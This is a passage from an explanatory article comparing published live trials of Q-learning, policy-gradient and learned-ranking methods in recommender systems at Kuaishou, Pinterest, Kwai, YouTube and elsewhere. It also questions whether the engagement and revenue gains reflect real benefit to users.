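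A return visit is a difficult reward to learn from. It comes hours or days after the recommendations, it depends partly on holidays and news, and heavy users come back quickly whatever they see. Cai and colleagues divide the actual time until the next visit by the predicted time, so lower scores are better. If the model predicts that a heavy user will return in two hours and the user returns in three, the score is 1.5. If it predicts 40 hours for an occasional user who returns in 30, the score is 0.75. They also train separate policies for heavy and light users.

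The standard actor-critic method, TD3, was too unstable to test live. The researchers' version ran for more than 100 days against the automatic search. App openings settled 0.45% above the baseline, daily users 0.2% and next-day retention 0.053%. The researchers consider a gain of 0.1% in daily users or 0.01% in retention statistically significant on a service of this size. All three gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply, so a three-week test would have missed much of the effect.

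Besides the Q-values for return visits, the actor maximised a second set for watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, comments and similar reactions. In that sum, a like counts as much as one more second of watching, so the designers still had to choose weights for the reward even though they had removed them from the ranking formula.

Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects user satisfaction, but they didn't test this. A viewer may open the app again because she enjoyed the last session or because she has formed a habit she would like to break, and the reward is the same in either case.

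### Q-learning at Pinterest and Kwai

Ben Ayed and colleagues tested Q-learning more fairly than Spotify did. Their live test at Pinterest covered 40 million users and compared double Q-learning with a policy that showed the video with the highest predicted chance of being saved. The Q-learner used that same prediction as its reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of counting future rewards.

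Several design choices made the huge catalogue easier to handle. The network started with the weights of the existing prediction model, so it initially ranked videos about as well as the short-sighted policy. When exploring, it chose only among the top quarter of actions by Q-value, and in live use it ranked only the candidates that an earlier stage had selected. The steady reward also helped. In a smaller experiment, an agent rewarded with the predicted probability of a save improved throughout, while one rewarded with 1 or 0 had made no progress after 500,000 samples.

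| Change from short-sighted ranking | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |
| Hidden | −2.5% | Not reported |

These are large gains for a live test, but the baseline was weaker than YouTube's because it ranked only by predicted saves, while most large services combine several predictions. The most important comparison here is between Q-learning and short-sighted ranking for the same reward. The trial shows that Q-learning can do better on that comparison, but not that it would beat a fully tuned production system.

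Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, applied Q-learning to the relationship between a viewer and an author whose videos or streams she watches. The state describes the viewer, the author, their past interactions and the time since the last one. The action raises or lowers that author's items in the ranking. There are separate Q-values for clicks, longer views, follows and paid virtual gifts, and engineers choose which to use based on what they want to increase.

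A viewer may not interact with the same author again for weeks, and by then the record of their last interaction may be gone. The engineers could match consecutive interactions in only 47% of cases, so they trained a network to predict the missing next state. Gifts were also rare, at about 0.01% of samples, and the network learned about them partly from the more common clicks and views.

On Kwai's live streams, the engineers used the values for follows and gifts, and tested the system on more than 20 million people from July to October 2024. Revenue rose by 38.6% over the existing ranking model, with a confidence interval from 13% to 60%. On Kuaishou's short videos, they used the value for watch time. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The services differ too much to attribute the difference in results to the reward alone, but the engineers could use the same learner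 for two different aims without any change in what viewers liked.

Li and colleagues also compared several methods on simulated users. Sessions lasted 2.0 requests with the ranking model, 4.3 with the actor-critic TD3 and 5.4 with plain DQN. However, users clicked only 41% of DQN's recommendations, compared with 59% of the ranking model's. Q-learning had no obvious disadvantage here, but the methods might compare differently on real viewers.

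### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

YouTube's later system estimates long-term values without Q-learning's one-step update. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) wait until the later rewards have come in, then train the network on their discounted sum. In the two-cell corridor, the far cell's target would be the 0.9 that actually followed rather than an estimate for the near cell, so an error in one estimate can't enter another's target. But the network learns only about the policy in use and needs fresh data from it. YouTube trains each version on a small share of traffic, such as 1%, from the past few days.

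The state is the user and the candidate videos, the action is the order in which to show them, and the main reward is satisfaction with the videos watched. For each video, the network estimates how much more future reward follows if the user clicks it than if she leaves the page. Leaving can also lead to reward, because people who leave one page often return through another. If a click leads to a total reward of 10 and leaving leads to 6, the click adds only 4.

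The best order also depends on how many viewers leave before reaching the next video. Suppose 10% of viewers click video X and 10% leave on seeing it, while 20% click video Y and 60% leave, and the rest go on to the next video. A click on X adds 4 and a click on Y adds 6, so on its own Y adds an average of 1.2 per viewer and X adds 0.4. But showing X first yields 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.36, more than the 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.28 from showing Y first, because most viewers leave at Y before they see X. Wu and colleagues prove that the best order ranks videos by the share of clicks among clicks and departures, multiplied by the value a click adds. X scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and Y scores 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so X goes first.

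The first version multiplied the click rate by the added value. It beat a tuned formula by 0.21% on a measure of long-term satisfaction (confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Accounting for departures added a further 0.66%. YouTube launched the system on its watch page, then on the home page and in its short-video feed. Wu and colleagues defer two methods to future work, learning from other policies' data and one-step updates, and don't explain why they didn't use them.

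### Policy gradients and generative recommenders

These published systems don't show a general move from Q-learning to policy gradients. In 2019, Ie and colleagues described a policy-gradient recommender as very scalable and effective on a large commercial service, and Pinterest and Kwai tested forms of Q-learning years later. The usual alternative to Q-learning is still a weighted sum. According to Wu and colleagues, most ranking systems in use in 2024, including those at Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, combined predictions in a hand-designed formula and searched for good weights.

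Engineers mostly cite cost and risk as reasons to avoid reinforcement learning. Ben Ayed and colleagues name the difficulty of exploring hundreds of millions of items and the expense of rebuilding systems designed for supervised learning. Both problems apply to policy gradients as well. Several of the papers discuss problems particular to Q-learning, such as unstable training and inflated values for actions missing from the log, usually along with a remedy.

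In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Makeev and colleagues (2026) chose a policy gradient method for the stage that selects candidates. They trained it on a public log of five billion music interactions. The state is the listener's history and the action is a track. The reward is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track played, so a like counts as much as ten complete plays. They used logged data because learning from a live service needs infrastructure that updates the policy as reactions arrive. They multiplied up to ten importance weights together and capped the result.

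They had no live test and instead estimated each policy's reward per session in three ways. The old policy's actual average was 0.586.

| Trained to predict or maximise | Reweighted log | Simulated listeners | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next track | 1.307 | 0.528 | 0.605 |
| The next track liked or finished | 1.332 | 0.538 | 0.618 |
| Reward over the session | 1.468 | 0.540 | 0.631 |

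The policy gradient method ranked first on every estimate. But the estimates for a single policy differ by a factor of more than two, which is far more than the policies differ from each other. The ranking is encouraging, but the size of the gain is unknown until someone tests the method on listeners.

Generative recommenders instead produce the identifier of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model produces a word. Some developers then apply reinforcement learning, but this doesn't necessarily maximise long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues argue that the training of OneRec and OxygenREC, two such systems in use, makes their output agree with the existing ranker instead. If so, a company that replaced Q-learning with one of these systems would be going back to short-sighted ranking.

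None of the live trials compares Q-learning with a policy gradient method on the same service with the same reward, so they can't show which works better for subjective preferences.

### What counted as success

Every live trial of value-based learning described here, except Spotify's, raised the metric its engineers had chosen. Companies are more likely to publish successes, so the true success rate is probably lower. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that Q-learning and related methods don't work at all when the reward comes from people.

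Whether users benefited is much less clear, partly because of how the companies define their measures. Li and colleagues count session length, watch time and click rate as "user satisfaction". Pinterest's figures allow a rough check, since saving a video is a more deliberate act than watching one. Real users watched 8.85% more videos but saved only 3.69% more, so they saved about 5% fewer per video watched. The simulated users had saved about 2% more per video. The Q-learner did what it was trained to do, since its reward was the total number of saves and a longer session offers more chances to save something. A viewer who cares about the quality of each video might have preferred the old ranking.

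In Kwai's trial, revenue rose by 38.6%, but the number of people who sent gifts in a week rose by only 5.4%. If both figures are right, the average giver spent roughly 30% more. Some givers may have been happy to support a favourite performer and others may have regretted it, but the trial didn't measure this.

Even when satisfaction is the goal, the result depends on where a company measures it. In an experiment, Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving the page to zero, so the ranker ignored what people would do elsewhere on YouTube. The contribution from the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the total across the service fell by 0.46%. A team that measured only the watch page would have reported an improvement.

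Neither figure includes the value of what people would do outside YouTube. The reports on the trials of value-based learning at Facebook, Spotify, Pinterest and Kwai, and on Kuaishou's trial on return visits, include no viewer survey, though Kuaishou and Facebook have surveyed viewers in other work.
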